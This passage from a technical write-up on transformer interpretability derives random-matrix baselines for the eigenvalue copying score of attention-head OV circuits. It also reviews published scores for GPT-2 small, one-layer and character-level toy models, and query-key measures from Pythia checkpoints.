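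The narrow spread also makes the score very sensitive to a slight tendency to copy. Adding 1, the standard deviation of a single entry, to every diagonal entry of a Ginibre matrix with $N = 64$ shifts all its eigenvalues to the right by 1. The trace rises by 64, the denominator hardly changes, and the score averages about 0.19, eight standard deviations above zero. Yet multiplying a typical vector of length 1 by this matrix gives the vector itself plus a random vector of length about 8, so the copied part makes up only about 1/65 of the output's squared length. A score can therefore be far outside the random range even when copying accounts for little of the matrix's output.

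### Correcting for a product of matrices

The entries of the core matrix $C = W_V W_O$ are not independent even when all the weights are, because two entries in the same row of $C$ both depend on the same row of $W_V$. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2026) points out the same problem for the scores a head computes from its query and key matrices, and concludes that a circular-law theorem for matrices with independent entries does not apply directly. Earlier work had replaced the attention matrix with one built from independent entries, but this gives the wrong distribution of singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions.

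For the OV circuit, the size of the correction depends on the ratio $c = d_{\text{head}}/d_{\text{model}}$. Write $n$ for $d_{\text{head}}$ and $m$ for $d_{\text{model}}$, and let all the weights have variance 1. One can factor $W_V$ as $LQ$, where $L$ is an $n \times n$ matrix and the $n$ rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

$$C = L\,(Q W_O).$$

$QW_O$ is a real Ginibre matrix, because perpendicular unit-length combinations of independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance are also independent Gaussian numbers with that variance. So $C$ is a Ginibre matrix multiplied by $L$, which has the same singular values as $W_V$. If those singular values were all equal, $L$ would be a multiple of a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and $C$ would be a rescaled Ginibre matrix, with the same distribution of scores as a Ginibre matrix.

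The singular values of a wide, short Gaussian matrix are close to equal. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on rectangular Gaussian matrices, puts them between about $(1-\sqrt c)\sqrt m$ and $(1+\sqrt c)\sqrt m$. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, $n = 64$ and $m = 768$, $c$ is $1/12$ and they range from 0.71 to 1.29 times $\sqrt m$. When $c = 1$ they range from near zero to twice $\sqrt m$. Elhage and colleagues give typical values of $c$ from 1/10 to 1/100, so it makes sense that their random OV circuits looked like Ginibre matrices.

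To get the width of the score, one needs to know how far from the origin the eigenvalues of $C$ lie. Determinants suggest the answer. The squared determinant of a matrix is the product of the squared absolute values of its eigenvalues. It is also a squared volume, which one can build up by adding one row at a time and multiplying by the squared distance of the new row from the span of the earlier ones. For an $n \times n$ Ginibre matrix, the first row has all $n$ dimensions available and the last has only one, so these squared distances average $n, n-1, \dots, 1$. For $W_V$, whose $n$ rows lie in $m$ dimensions, they average $m, m-1, \dots, m-n+1$. Pairing the two lists from their small ends gives the factors

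$$k\,(m - n + k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n .$$

Now suppose that the $k$-th factor is roughly the squared absolute value of the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue. This is a guess, because a product doesn't determine its factors. For a single Ginibre matrix, the guess gives squared distances of $1, 2, \dots, N$, which is the circular law. For the product, let $t = k/n$ be the fraction of eigenvalues at or inside a given distance. The largest squared distance is $nm$, and dividing by it gives

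$$\frac{r^2}{r_{\text{edge}}^2} = t\,(1 - c + ct).$$

The physics literature confirms the guess. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived the eigenvalue distribution for a product of any number of Gaussian matrices as their dimensions go to infinity. For two matrices their equation is

$$(M + 1)\left(\frac{M}{R} + 1\right) = \frac{|z|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

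where $\sigma$ is the radius of the disk that contains the eigenvalues, $R$ is $d_{\text{model}}/d_{\text{head}}$ in the present case, and $M + 1$ equals the fraction of eigenvalues inside the circle of radius $|z|$. Putting $M = t - 1$ and $1/R = c$ gives the formula above. The group also simulated 100,000 products of a $100 \times 200$ and a $200 \times 100$ matrix. The histogram matched the formula except at the rim of the disk, where the finite size blurs the edge, and the blur shrank as the matrices grew.

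Burda and colleagues worked with complex entries, while a head's weights are real. Byun and Noda (2025), in *Real Eigenvalues of Asymmetric Wishart Matrices*, treat a family of real products that includes $W_V W_O$ with independent Gaussian weights. In their scaling, the limiting density at distance $r$ from the origin is

$$\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{4r^2 + \varrho^2}}, \qquad \varrho = \frac1c - 1 .$$

Integrating this over a disk of radius $r$ gives $t = \frac12\big(\sqrt{4r^2 + \varrho^2} - \varrho\big)$. Solving for $r^2$ gives $r^2 = t(t + \varrho) = t(1 - c + ct)/c$. Dividing this by its value at $t = 1$ gives the same law.

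For GPT-2 small's shape, the product has slightly more real eigenvalues than a single Ginibre matrix. The leading term of Byun and Noda's formula gives 6.5 for the product, compared with 6.4 from the leading term for one matrix. When $c = 1$, the leading term of their formula gives 9.0. A product of $k$ square Gaussian matrices has about $\sqrt{2kN/\pi}$ real eigenvalues, so longer products have more.

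The width of the score now follows. The trace of $C$ is a sum of $nm$ products of independent weights, each with variance 1, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{nm}$. That is also the radius of the disk, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator:

$$\text{sd}(s) \approx \frac{1}{n\,I(c)}, \qquad I(c) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{t\,(1 - c + ct)}\;dt .$$

As $c$ approaches zero, $I$ approaches $2/3$ and the width approaches $1.5/n$, the Ginibre value. At $c = 1$, the square root simplifies to $t$, so $I$ is $1/2$ and the width is $2/n$. The score spreads more at $c = 1$ because more eigenvalues lie near the origin, which makes the denominator smaller relative to the trace.

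The full OV circuit has the core $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, a product of four matrices. If all four are independent and Gaussian, the general equation of Burda and colleagues adds one factor to the radial law for each extra matrix:

$$\frac{r^2}{r_{\text{edge}}^2} = t\,(1 - c + ct)^2\,(1 - c' + c't), \qquad c' = \frac{d_{\text{head}}}{n_{\text{vocab}}} .$$

With 50,257 tokens, $c'$ is about 0.001, and the last factor has almost no effect. The disk's radius again equals the standard deviation of the trace, so the width is 1 divided by the product of $n$ and the average of $r/r_{\text{edge}}$.

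| Random model of the core matrix | sd$(s) \times d_{\text{head}}$ | $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ | $d_{\text{head}} = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian matrix | 1.50 | 0.0234 | 0.0117 |
| $W_V W_O$, $c = 1/12$ | 1.53 | 0.0238 | 0.0119 |
| Full circuit, $c = 1/12$, large vocabulary | 1.55 | 0.0243 | 0.0121 |
| $W_V W_O$, $c = 1/2$ | 1.68 | 0.0263 | 0.0131 |
| $W_V W_O$, $c = 1$ | 2.00 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 |

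For a model shaped like GPT-2 small, the correction only changes the width from 0.023 to 0.024. GPT-2 small uses the transpose of $W_E$ as $W_U$, so the two are not independent. If $W_E$ is Gaussian, it has enough columns that $W_E W_E^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the full circuit has nearly the same width as the bare one. The Ginibre figure is good enough for ordinary heads, but it is too narrow by a quarter for a toy model whose single head has the same dimension as its residual stream.

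### Random values of the other variants

The random-matrix baseline is zero for the copying score, but not for every statistic that researchers compute from the same eigenvalues. These baselines are easy to calculate because, away from the real line, the eigenvalues of a large Gaussian matrix, or of a product of such matrices, are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, whatever their distance.

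By symmetry, half the eigenvalues have a positive real part, and these hold half of the total absolute value. The positive-mass fraction counts only real parts, so its random value is the average over all angles of $\cos\theta$, with negative cosines counted as zero:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac1\pi \approx 0.32 .$$

The fraction falls below one half because imaginary parts add only to the denominator.

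The variant that counts only strictly real, positive eigenvalues depends on $N$. For a Ginibre matrix, the real eigenvalues have density $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ along the line, so the positive ones sum to

$$\int_0^{\sqrt N} \frac{x}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{N}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.20\,N .$$

Dividing by $\frac23 N^{3/2}$ leaves $0.30/\sqrt N$, which is 0.037 for $N = 64$. A random product $W_V W_O$ with GPT-2 small's dimensions gives 0.038. This variant is also noisy, because only about three eigenvalues contribute to its numerator.

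| Quantity | Random value | At $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Copying score $s$ | 0 | 0 |
| Share of eigenvalues with positive real part | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Share of total absolute value held by those eigenvalues | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Positive real parts over total absolute value | $1/\pi$ | 0.32 |
| Strictly real, positive eigenvalues over total absolute value | $0.30/\sqrt N$ | 0.04 |
| Imaginary share | $2/\pi$ | 0.64 |

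The last row, for Li's measure of rotation, is the average of $|\sin\theta|$. Because Li's formula for the positive-mass fraction is ambiguous, a reported value of 0.5 could be exactly what random weights give (if the formula means the third row) or more than ten times the random value (if it means the fifth).

A random head has $P = 0.32$, so the conversion $s = 2P - 1$ would give it a copying score of −0.36. A reader who used this conversion would mistake a head with no structure for a moderately strong suppressor.

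### The most extreme of 144 random heads

Researchers usually score every head in a model and look at the ones that stand out, so the useful comparison is with the most extreme score that chance would produce. With random weights, the trace of $W_V W_O$ is a sum of 49,152 independent products, so both the trace and the score closely follow a normal distribution. The score's standard deviation is 0.024, so if all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had random weights, about two thirds would score between −0.024 and 0.024, and around seven would score above 0.047 or below −0.047.

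The largest absolute score among the 144 heads has a median of 0.067. For all 144 to stay within $z$ standard deviations of zero half the time, each must do so with probability $0.5^{1/144} = 0.9952$, which gives $z = 2.8$. A randomly initialised model of this shape therefore typically has one head at about 0.07, positive or negative. The chance that any of the 144 reaches 0.1 is about 1 in 250. In a model with 1,024 heads of dimension 128, such as Llama-2-7B-chat, the larger number of heads makes an extreme score more likely, but the standard deviation of each head's score is half as large, so the typical maximum drops to 0.04.

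Very small heads need much more caution. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* studies two heads of dimension 4 in a residual stream of 8. It contrasts their spectra with the symmetric ones typical of random matrices, citing Tarnowski. The formula for a product of two matrices with $c = 1/2$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.4, but it is meant for large matrices and is only a rough guide for four eigenvalues. Even the more extreme of the two QK scores, −0.65, is less than two standard deviations from zero. The eigenvalues may well reflect what the heads learned, and the paper has other evidence about their roles, but the asymmetry alone doesn't rule out chance.

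These figures don't depend much on the weights being Gaussian. The standard deviation of the trace depends only on the variance of the weights. Numerical experiments by Edelman and colleagues suggest that normality is unimportant for their large-matrix results too, and Burda and colleagues expect their law to hold for a much wider class of matrices with independent entries. Independence and equal variance matter more, and training may not preserve either. If training leaves $W_V$ or $W_O$ with a few dominant singular values, a few eigenvalues can dominate the score, and it will spread well beyond 0.024 even when the directions that the head reads and writes are random.

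## Which random matrices make a fair comparison?

Gaussian weights describe a head before training. A score outside the Gaussian range therefore shows that training changed the head, but not that the head learned to copy. Copying depends on how the directions a head reads line up with the directions it writes, but a change in the singular values can widen the spread of scores even when these directions don't line up.

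In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found large changes in the singular values of BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B. At initialisation, the singular values of a weight matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. As Pythia trained, its value matrices developed singular values far above the law's upper limit, with more in block 20 than in block 2. The attention-output matrices stayed much closer to the law. The paper's NeurIPS version treats random-matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis", taking agreement with it as evidence of randomness and deviation as evidence of learning. Removing the deviating singular values damaged the models' predictions far more than removing others did, which supports this reading.

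This hypothesis is too broad to test for copying. A matrix $M$ has the same singular values as $-M$, so a head that raises the logits of the tokens it attends to can have the same singular values as one that lowers them by the same amounts. Staats and colleagues also analysed the matrices of whole layers, which combine the weights of all the heads. A fairer baseline for the copying score would keep a head's singular values and randomise only its singular vectors.

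### Why the centre stays at zero

The baseline is centred on zero for any random model that treats $W_O$ and $-W_O$ as equally likely when $W_V$, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are held fixed. As with Gaussian weights, replacing $W_O$ with $-W_O$ turns the core matrix $C$ into $-C$ and the score $s$ into $-s$. Every random head therefore has an equally likely partner with the opposite score, so the distribution of scores is symmetric about zero. This holds whether the embeddings are random or trained, and even if $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$. The same argument applies to the bare OV matrix, and it also works if the sign of $W_V$ is changed instead of $W_O$.

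Some ways of scrambling a head don't meet the condition. For example, shuffling the entries of a trained $W_O$ keeps their mean. If that mean isn't zero, the shuffled matrix and its negative are not equally likely, so the average score can differ from zero even though the shuffling has destroyed whatever the head learned.

The symmetry also gives a whole-model test that doesn't depend on the width of the baseline. If the sign of each head's $W_O$ is an independent coin toss, so is the sign of its score. Out of 144 heads, 72 should score above zero on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A model with 100 positive heads would be more than four standard deviations above that average, and no choice of singular values or embeddings could explain the difference.

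For the positive-mass fraction, changing the sign of $W_O$ swaps the positive part $P$ with the negative part $N$, so the two have the same average. That average depends on how much of the spectrum is imaginary. It is $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ for a large Gaussian matrix and $1/2$ for a random matrix whose eigenvalues are all real. A poor choice of baseline can therefore shift this variant's centre as well as its width.

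### A random head that scores +1

The simplest head with unequal singular values has only one that isn't zero. Its bare OV matrix is $\sigma u v^\top$, where $v$ is the direction it reads, $u$ is the direction it writes (both of length 1) and $\sigma$ is the singular value. Applying the matrix to $u$ gives

$$(\sigma u v^\top)\,u = \sigma (v \cdot u)\,u,$$

so $u$ is an eigenvector with the real eigenvalue $\sigma(v \cdot u)$. All the other eigenvalues are zero, and the score is

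$$s = \frac{\sigma (v\cdot u)}{|\sigma (v\cdot u)|} = \pm 1 .$$

If $u$ and $v$ are random, the score is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1. The Gaussian baseline for a head of GPT-2 small's shape has a standard deviation of 0.024. By that baseline, every head with random $u$ and $v$ would be more than 40 standard deviations from zero.

A typical random head of rank one hardly copies at all, because it writes almost at right angles to what it reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, notes that the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$. The head still scores ±1 because the small size of its eigenvalue cancels out of the score.

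A second singular value reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the two are equal, the nonzero eigenvalues are close to those of a rescaled $2 \times 2$ Gaussian matrix. The score is exactly ±1 when both eigenvalues are real and have the same sign. The determinant is positive in that case and also when the eigenvalues are complex. It is positive with probability 0.50, and the eigenvalues are complex with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.29$, so about one random head in five ($0.50 - 0.29 = 0.21$) scores +1 or −1. Integrating over the matrix entries gives a standard deviation of 0.67 for the score.

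If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the width is about $1.5/k$ for reasonably large $k$. This is the Gaussian formula with $k$ in place of the head dimension. It gives a width of 0.05 for $k = 32$, 0.09 for $k = 16$ and 0.19 for $k = 8$.

Singular values in real heads usually fall off without reaching zero, and then the small ones matter too. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ be the singular values, with $n = d_{\text{head}}$ much smaller than $d_{\text{model}}$, and let $t$ be the fraction of eigenvalues within distance $r$ of the origin. For large matrices with random directions, and in suitable units of length,

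$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{r^2 + \sigma_i^2(1-t)} = 1, \qquad \text{sd}(s) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of } \sigma_i^2}}{n \int_0^1 r\,dt}.$$

If all the $\sigma_i$ are 1, the left-hand equation gives $r^2 = t$, which is the circular law, and the width is $1.5/n$.

Suppose that 8 of 64 singular values are ten times as large as the other 56. Solving the equation numerically gives a width of about 0.055. Treating the head as having only the eight strong directions would give 0.19, even though they account for 93% of the sum of squares. The difference arises because the 56 weaker directions add little to the trace but noticeably increase the denominator. The width is still more than twice the Gaussian value, so a score of 0.1 is less than two standard deviations from zero, compared with four under the Gaussian baseline.

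No general rule describes how uneven the singular values of trained heads are. Wang remarks that the effective rank of a head's matrices is often far below $d_{\text{head}}$, although all $d_{\text{head}}$ singular values are numerically nonzero. But O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, found that the query–key matrices of fourteen models generally have a large effective rank. Since heads vary, each one needs a baseline calculated from its own singular values.

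### Building the matched-spectrum baseline

A matched-spectrum baseline does this by keeping a head's singular values and replacing its input and output directions with random ones. Write the bare OV matrix as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values on its diagonal and the columns of $V$ and $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the directions that the head reads and writes. Replacing $U$ and $V$ with random sets of perpendicular unit vectors, $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$, gives a head that responds as strongly as the original but in arbitrary directions. Its core matrix is

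$$\tilde C = \Sigma\, \tilde V^\top \tilde U ,$$

by the same swap of factors that reduces the full OV circuit to 64 rows.

Only $\tilde U$ needs to be drawn at random. Rotating $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$ together doesn't change the eigenvalues, so only their relative orientation matters, and $\tilde V$ can be fixed as the first $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinate axes. The product $\tilde V^\top \tilde U$ is then the first $d_{\text{head}}$ rows of $\tilde U$.

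```
input: W_V, W_O, and the head's observed score s

1.  S = diagonal matrix of the d_head largest
        singular values of W_O · W_V
2.  repeat 10,000 times:
3.      fill a d_model × d_head matrix with Gaussian numbers
4.      make its columns perpendicular and of length 1
5.      Q = its first d_head rows
6.      C = S · Q
7.      record the copying score of C
8.  width = root mean square of the recorded scores
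9.  z     = s / width
10. p     = share of recorded scores at least as far from 0 as s
```

Step 8 uses the root mean square because the symmetry argument fixes the true mean at zero. Step 10 is needed because a z-score is hard to interpret when the random scores don't follow a bell curve. For example, any head of rank one gets a z-score of +1 or −1 and a $p$ of 1. The large number of repetitions makes it possible to test many heads at once. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 144 heads at about 5%, a head must have a $p$ below 0.00035 to count as significant.

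For the full circuit, step 6 becomes $\tilde C = \Sigma\,\tilde V^\top W_E W_U \tilde U$, which keeps the trained embeddings. Both sets of directions, $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$, should then be random, because the embeddings affect different directions differently, which can change the width.

If the weights are Gaussian, this procedure gives the same result as the Gaussian baseline. Gaussian matrices have no preferred directions, so their singular vectors are already random and independent of their singular values. The two baselines differ only when training changes the singular values.

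The trace doesn't need any simulation. For random directions, the trace of the bare matrix has mean zero and variance exactly $\|M\|_F^2 / d_{\text{model}}$, where $\|M\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, so its z-score is

$$z_{\text{trace}} = \frac{\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\;\text{tr}(M)}{\|M\|_F}.$$

The bare matrix of the invented "he" and "she" head has trace 1 and norm $\sqrt5$ in three dimensions. This gives $z = 0.77$, which is unremarkable, as expected for such a small example.

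For heads with few active directions, the trace can detect copying that the copying score can't distinguish from chance. A rank-one head that writes exactly the direction it reads has the largest possible trace for its size, and in 768 dimensions its $z_{\text{trace}}$ is $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. Its copying score is +1, the same as half of all random rank-one heads. Because the score divides by the eigenvalues' magnitudes, it can't distinguish an accurate copier from a head that happens to write at 89 degrees, rather than 91, to the direction it reads.

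### Matched baselines for query–key matrices

The fullest published use of a matched-spectrum baseline is Li's July 2026 study, and it concerns query–key matrices rather than OV circuits.

An example from O'Desky shows why a baseline is needed there. A researcher named Migliarini had taken the symmetric part of one GPT-2 head's query–key matrix, the average of the matrix and its transpose, and found that 33 of its 64 largest eigenvalues by absolute value were negative. Migliarini suggested that the negative eigenvalues caused the head's self-suppressing behaviour. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads and found that the symmetric part had exactly as many negative as positive eigenvalues in every one. The reason is algebraic. Writing $Q$ and $K$ for the query and key matrices, a token's score on itself is

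$$(Qx)\cdot(Kx) = \tfrac14 \|Qx + Kx\|^2 - \tfrac14 \|Qx - Kx\|^2 ,$$

which has $d_{\text{head}}$ squares with a plus sign and $d_{\text{head}}$ with a minus sign. The count comes out even whenever the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are linearly independent of one another, as they are in almost any random head. Having about half the eigenvalues negative is therefore no evidence of suppression.

Li measured how directional a head is, meaning how much its query–key score changes when two tokens swap roles. One measure divides the norm of the antisymmetric part, $M_A = \frac12(M - M^\top)$, by the norm of $M$. Expanding the square gives

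$$\frac{\|M_A\|_F^2}{\|M\|_F^2} = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\text{tr}(M^2)}{\|M\|_F^2}\right).$$

For random directions, the trace term averages $1/d_{\text{model}}$, so the ratio of norms is close to $1/\sqrt2$. Li's simulations gave 0.707. A researcher who expected a score of zero would conclude that random heads were strongly directional. For the other measure, the imaginary share of the eigenvalues, the simulated baseline was 0.608. This is slightly below the large-matrix value of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, probably because about a tenth of the eigenvalues of a matrix this size are real and add nothing to the numerator.

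In GPT-2 small, 141 of the 144 heads were more than two standard deviations from these random baselines on at least one measure, and 140 were on the antisymmetric share. We would expect about seven by chance on a single measure, so training has clearly aligned the query and key directions in nearly every head. But because almost all heads pass this test, passing it is little evidence of what a particular head does.

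Heads with near-random spectra can also be important, at least on the query–key side. Li studied models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. The heads that attended most strongly to the previous token had imaginary shares of about 0.61, close to the random value, while the median for all heads was between 0.40 and 0.45. When Li took one such head in Pythia-410m and removed the part of the rotation that distinguishes forwards from backwards, the model's loss on repeated sequences rose about fourfold.

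Li also followed Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 22 public checkpoints each. Before training, every head was at the random baseline, with a median imaginary share of 0.61. The heads stayed there for roughly the first half-billion tokens. Attention to the previous token developed between one and four billion tokens, and the median imaginary share fell only afterwards, to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other. The untrained models are a useful check on the simulation, since their real initial weights gave the value expected for random directions.

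These results don't transfer directly to copying. In GPT-2 small, Li found no significant correlation between a head's OV copying and any of three query–key measures; for the antisymmetric share, the correlation was 0.06. The 141 heads therefore don't show how many OV circuits would differ from a matched-spectrum baseline. To find that number, someone would have to use the same method with a baseline calculated from the OV weights.

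### Should the baseline keep the singular values?

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue for discarding the singular values, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know which heads read from the parts of the residual stream that other heads write to. Earlier measures give more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few dominant directions can hide how much two heads overlap overall. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead treat each weight matrix as a 64-dimensional subspace and sum the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces. The sum ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones.

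Yamagiwa and colleagues use a pair of random subspaces as their baseline. The mean overlap between them is $d_{\text{head}}^2/d_{\text{model}}$, which is 5.33 in GPT-2 small, and their variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11. They compared this distribution with the measured overlaps for all 16 pairings of query, key, value and output matrices. The overlaps differed most from random between two query matrices and least between value and output matrices, where the measured values still had a visibly different spread from the theoretical ones. They caution against using the theoretical distribution as a null hypothesis in significance tests and recommend building a baseline from the observed weights.

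Random matrices used as a baseline for the copying score should keep each head's singular values, because the eigenvalues depend on them. Giving every random head equal singular values would produce a width of about 0.023 for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, which is almost the same as the Gaussian figure and far too narrow for a head with a few dominant directions. Subspace overlap can't replace the copying score, because it squares the cosines and is therefore the same for a head and its exact opposite.

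Wang kept the singular values when measuring the coupling between pairs of components, such as a head that writes to the residual stream and a later head that reads from it. Under random rotation, the squared coupling has a mean of exactly $1/d_{\text{model}}$ whatever the singular values, but its spread depends on them. The copying score is likewise always centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the singular values. Wang derived an exact formula for the variance, which avoids thousands of random draws for each pair, and checked it against simulations with 500 rotations. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% of head pairs lay more than two standard deviations from the mean on either side.

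In trained models, the proportions were much larger. For the coupling between one head's output and another's keys in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% were at least two below. Wang concluded that random rotation was a good reference for the whole population but a poor way to pick out exceptional pairs, since nearly half of all pairs would qualify. To select connections, Wang instead compared each pair with the median and spread of similar trained pairs.

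Comparing a head with other trained heads can show that it is unusual for its model, but this comparison would be risky for copying scores. If most heads in a model copy, the median score is well above zero, so a head that copies as much as its neighbours would look ordinary, and a head with no tendency either way would look unusually low. Testing whether a head's reading and writing directions line up more than expected by chance requires a comparison with random directions.

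## How far do trained heads lie from the random value?

Few people have published copying scores for trained heads, and most of those who did used very small models. The table lists the published sets of OV scores. Its last column gives the "width", which is the standard deviation of the score for Gaussian weights of the same shape, calculated from the formulas derived earlier.

| Trained model | Heads | Matrix | Reported scores | Width |
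|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only (Elhage and colleagues) | 12 | Full | 10 heads "significantly copying" | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 small (TransformerLens) | 144 | Bare and full | Heat maps; one last-layer head singled out as high | 0.024 |
| Number sequences (Bhargav and Gu) | 24 | "OV circuit" | Plot; last-layer heads negative | 0.026 if bare, 0.049 if full |
| Character-level, six layers | 24 | Full | Highest 0.615, next 0.35 | At most 0.047 |
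| Indirect objects, one layer | 2 | "OV matrix" | 1 and 0.55 | 0.4 if bare, 0.5 if full |

### The 2021 models

Elhage and colleagues plotted a histogram of the 12 scores from their one-layer model and judged that 10 heads were "significantly" copying, "if one trusts the eigenvalues as a summary statistic". They gave no numerical cut-off, so "significantly" reflects how the histogram looks rather than a statistical test.

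A statistical test would almost certainly have supported this conclusion. If random heads are equally likely to have positive and negative scores, the chance that at least 10 of 12 are positive is 79/4096, or about 2%, from the signs alone. With 64-dimensional heads, the size in most of the 2021 models, a random head scores above 0.1 about once in 50,000 draws, so ten such heads in one model could not be due to chance.

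The diagonal entries of the heads' matrices also tended strongly to be positive. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is not separate confirmation, because the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum. As a more independent check, they examined the largest entries in each matrix and again found copying in most heads.

The one-layer model's share of copying heads, ten out of twelve, is a poor guide to deeper models. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), notes that one-layer models have basic copying heads but much less in-context learning than two-layer models. In-context learning here means using earlier text to predict later tokens better. A one-layer model can do this only crudely, by repeating earlier tokens wherever they seem plausible, so it makes sense that it would use most of its heads for copying.

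In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a more useful kind of head, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. It relies on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and records at "Sally" that the word before it was "Aunt". The induction head uses that record in its keys.

If this account is right, an induction head needs two matrices that map a token to itself. Its OV circuit has to copy, and its QK circuit has to match the current token with the same token in the record. The matching matrix is

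$$W_E^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O' W_V'\, W_E ,$$

where the primes mark the weights of the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues calculated eigenvalue positivity for both circuits and plotted each head as a point, with one circuit on each axis. All the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are positive. Extending the Gaussian formula to a product of six matrices gives a width of about 0.033 for the matching score, slightly more than for the OV score because the product passes through two narrow heads.

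Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because their keys read unusually strongly from the previous-token head. The QK axis measures part of the same connection, so the result could seem circular. They replied that a strong connection need not be positive, and that their selection did not favour positive OV circuits.

The algebra supports them. They had measured the strength of the connection by

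$$\frac{\|W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O' W_V'\|_F}{\|W_Q^\top W_K\|_F\;\|W_O' W_V'\|_F},$$

which doesn't change if $W_K$ becomes $-W_K$, while the matching score changes sign. The induction head's own OV weights don't appear in the formula at all. (A bug distorted the published diagram of these strengths, as mentioned earlier, but the heads also attended as expected on repeated sequences of random tokens, so their identification doesn't depend on the diagram.)

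### Two heads with four dimensions each

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* gives exact scores for both heads of its one-layer model. Each input is two names, then one of them again, then a marker, and the correct output is the name that appeared only once. With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and the two heads together solve all of them.

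The two heads have OV scores of 1 and 0.55. Their query–key scores, −0.06 and −0.65, describe where they attend. Quoting a score without naming the circuit could therefore make the model's clearest copier look neutral, since its query–key score is near 0.

For four-dimensional heads, the large-matrix formulas give a width of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the matrix, so a score of 1 is only about two widths from zero. Such a score is more unusual than that distance suggests, because it requires all four eigenvalues to be real and positive. For a single $4\times4$ Gaussian matrix, all four are real with probability $2^{-3}$, or 1/8. When they are, they have the same distribution as the eigenvalues of a random symmetric Gaussian matrix, and integrating that distribution gives a chance of 0.0025 that all four are positive. The chance of a score of 1 is therefore about 3 in 10,000. It is probably somewhat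 higher for a product of matrices, whose eigenvalues are more often real, but it should still be small.

The score of 0.55 is little more than one width from zero, so a random head of this size could easily have it. The paper relies on other evidence that this head subtracts the wrong name, mainly that the head's output points along the difference between the two names' embeddings.

### One head in twenty-four

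The character-level model with the bracket-matching head from the first section was trained on texts by Nietzsche. It has six layers of four heads, and its author scored each head's full OV circuit, which has rank 64. One head in the last layer scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. The author considered only the top head a candidate for a copying head.

The width depends on the model's dimensions and vocabulary size, which is small because the tokens are single characters. The least favourable case is a product of four square matrices. The radial law then gives distances proportional to $t^2$, which average $1/3$, so the width is $3/64 = 0.047$. Even in that case, 0.615 is 13 widths from zero and 0.35 is more than 7, so the top head isn't the only one that stands out from Gaussian weights, although it also stands out from its trained neighbours. A matched-spectrum baseline would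 be wider if a few singular values dominate these heads, but probably not enough to make 0.35 unremarkable.

### What is missing for larger models

The best-known measurement on a real language model is in the TransformerLens notebook, which scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and displays the results as coloured grids. The accompanying text describes head 11 in layer 11, the last layer, as having a high score, but doesn't give the number. Because the colour scale runs from −1 to +1, a head that scores 0.1 is only faintly tinted and looks much like a head that scores zero, even though it is four widths from zero.

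Bhargav and Gu also plotted scores without listing them. Their three-layer model predicts the next vector in a numerical sequence. If they scored the full circuit, the width doubles to 0.049 because the vectors that stand in for tokens have 40 entries. The model's scores should not be judged by the same cut-off as those from GPT-2 small.

For Llama-2-7B-chat, Sun and colleagues ranked the heads by their trace-based substitute for the copying score. There seems to be no published distribution of the exact score for any Pythia, Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. The evidence therefore covers only toy models and GPT-2 small, and exact numbers are available for just four heads, two with four dimensions and two in the character-level model. It shows that trained heads can score far above chance, but not what fraction of heads do so in a modern model.

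Nobody seems to have published copying scores at successive stages of training either. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* follows the formation of induction heads during training, but it defines them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. Li's study of Pythia checkpoints examined query–key matrices. The later version of *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* lists training as an open question, including when its two heads take on their different roles.

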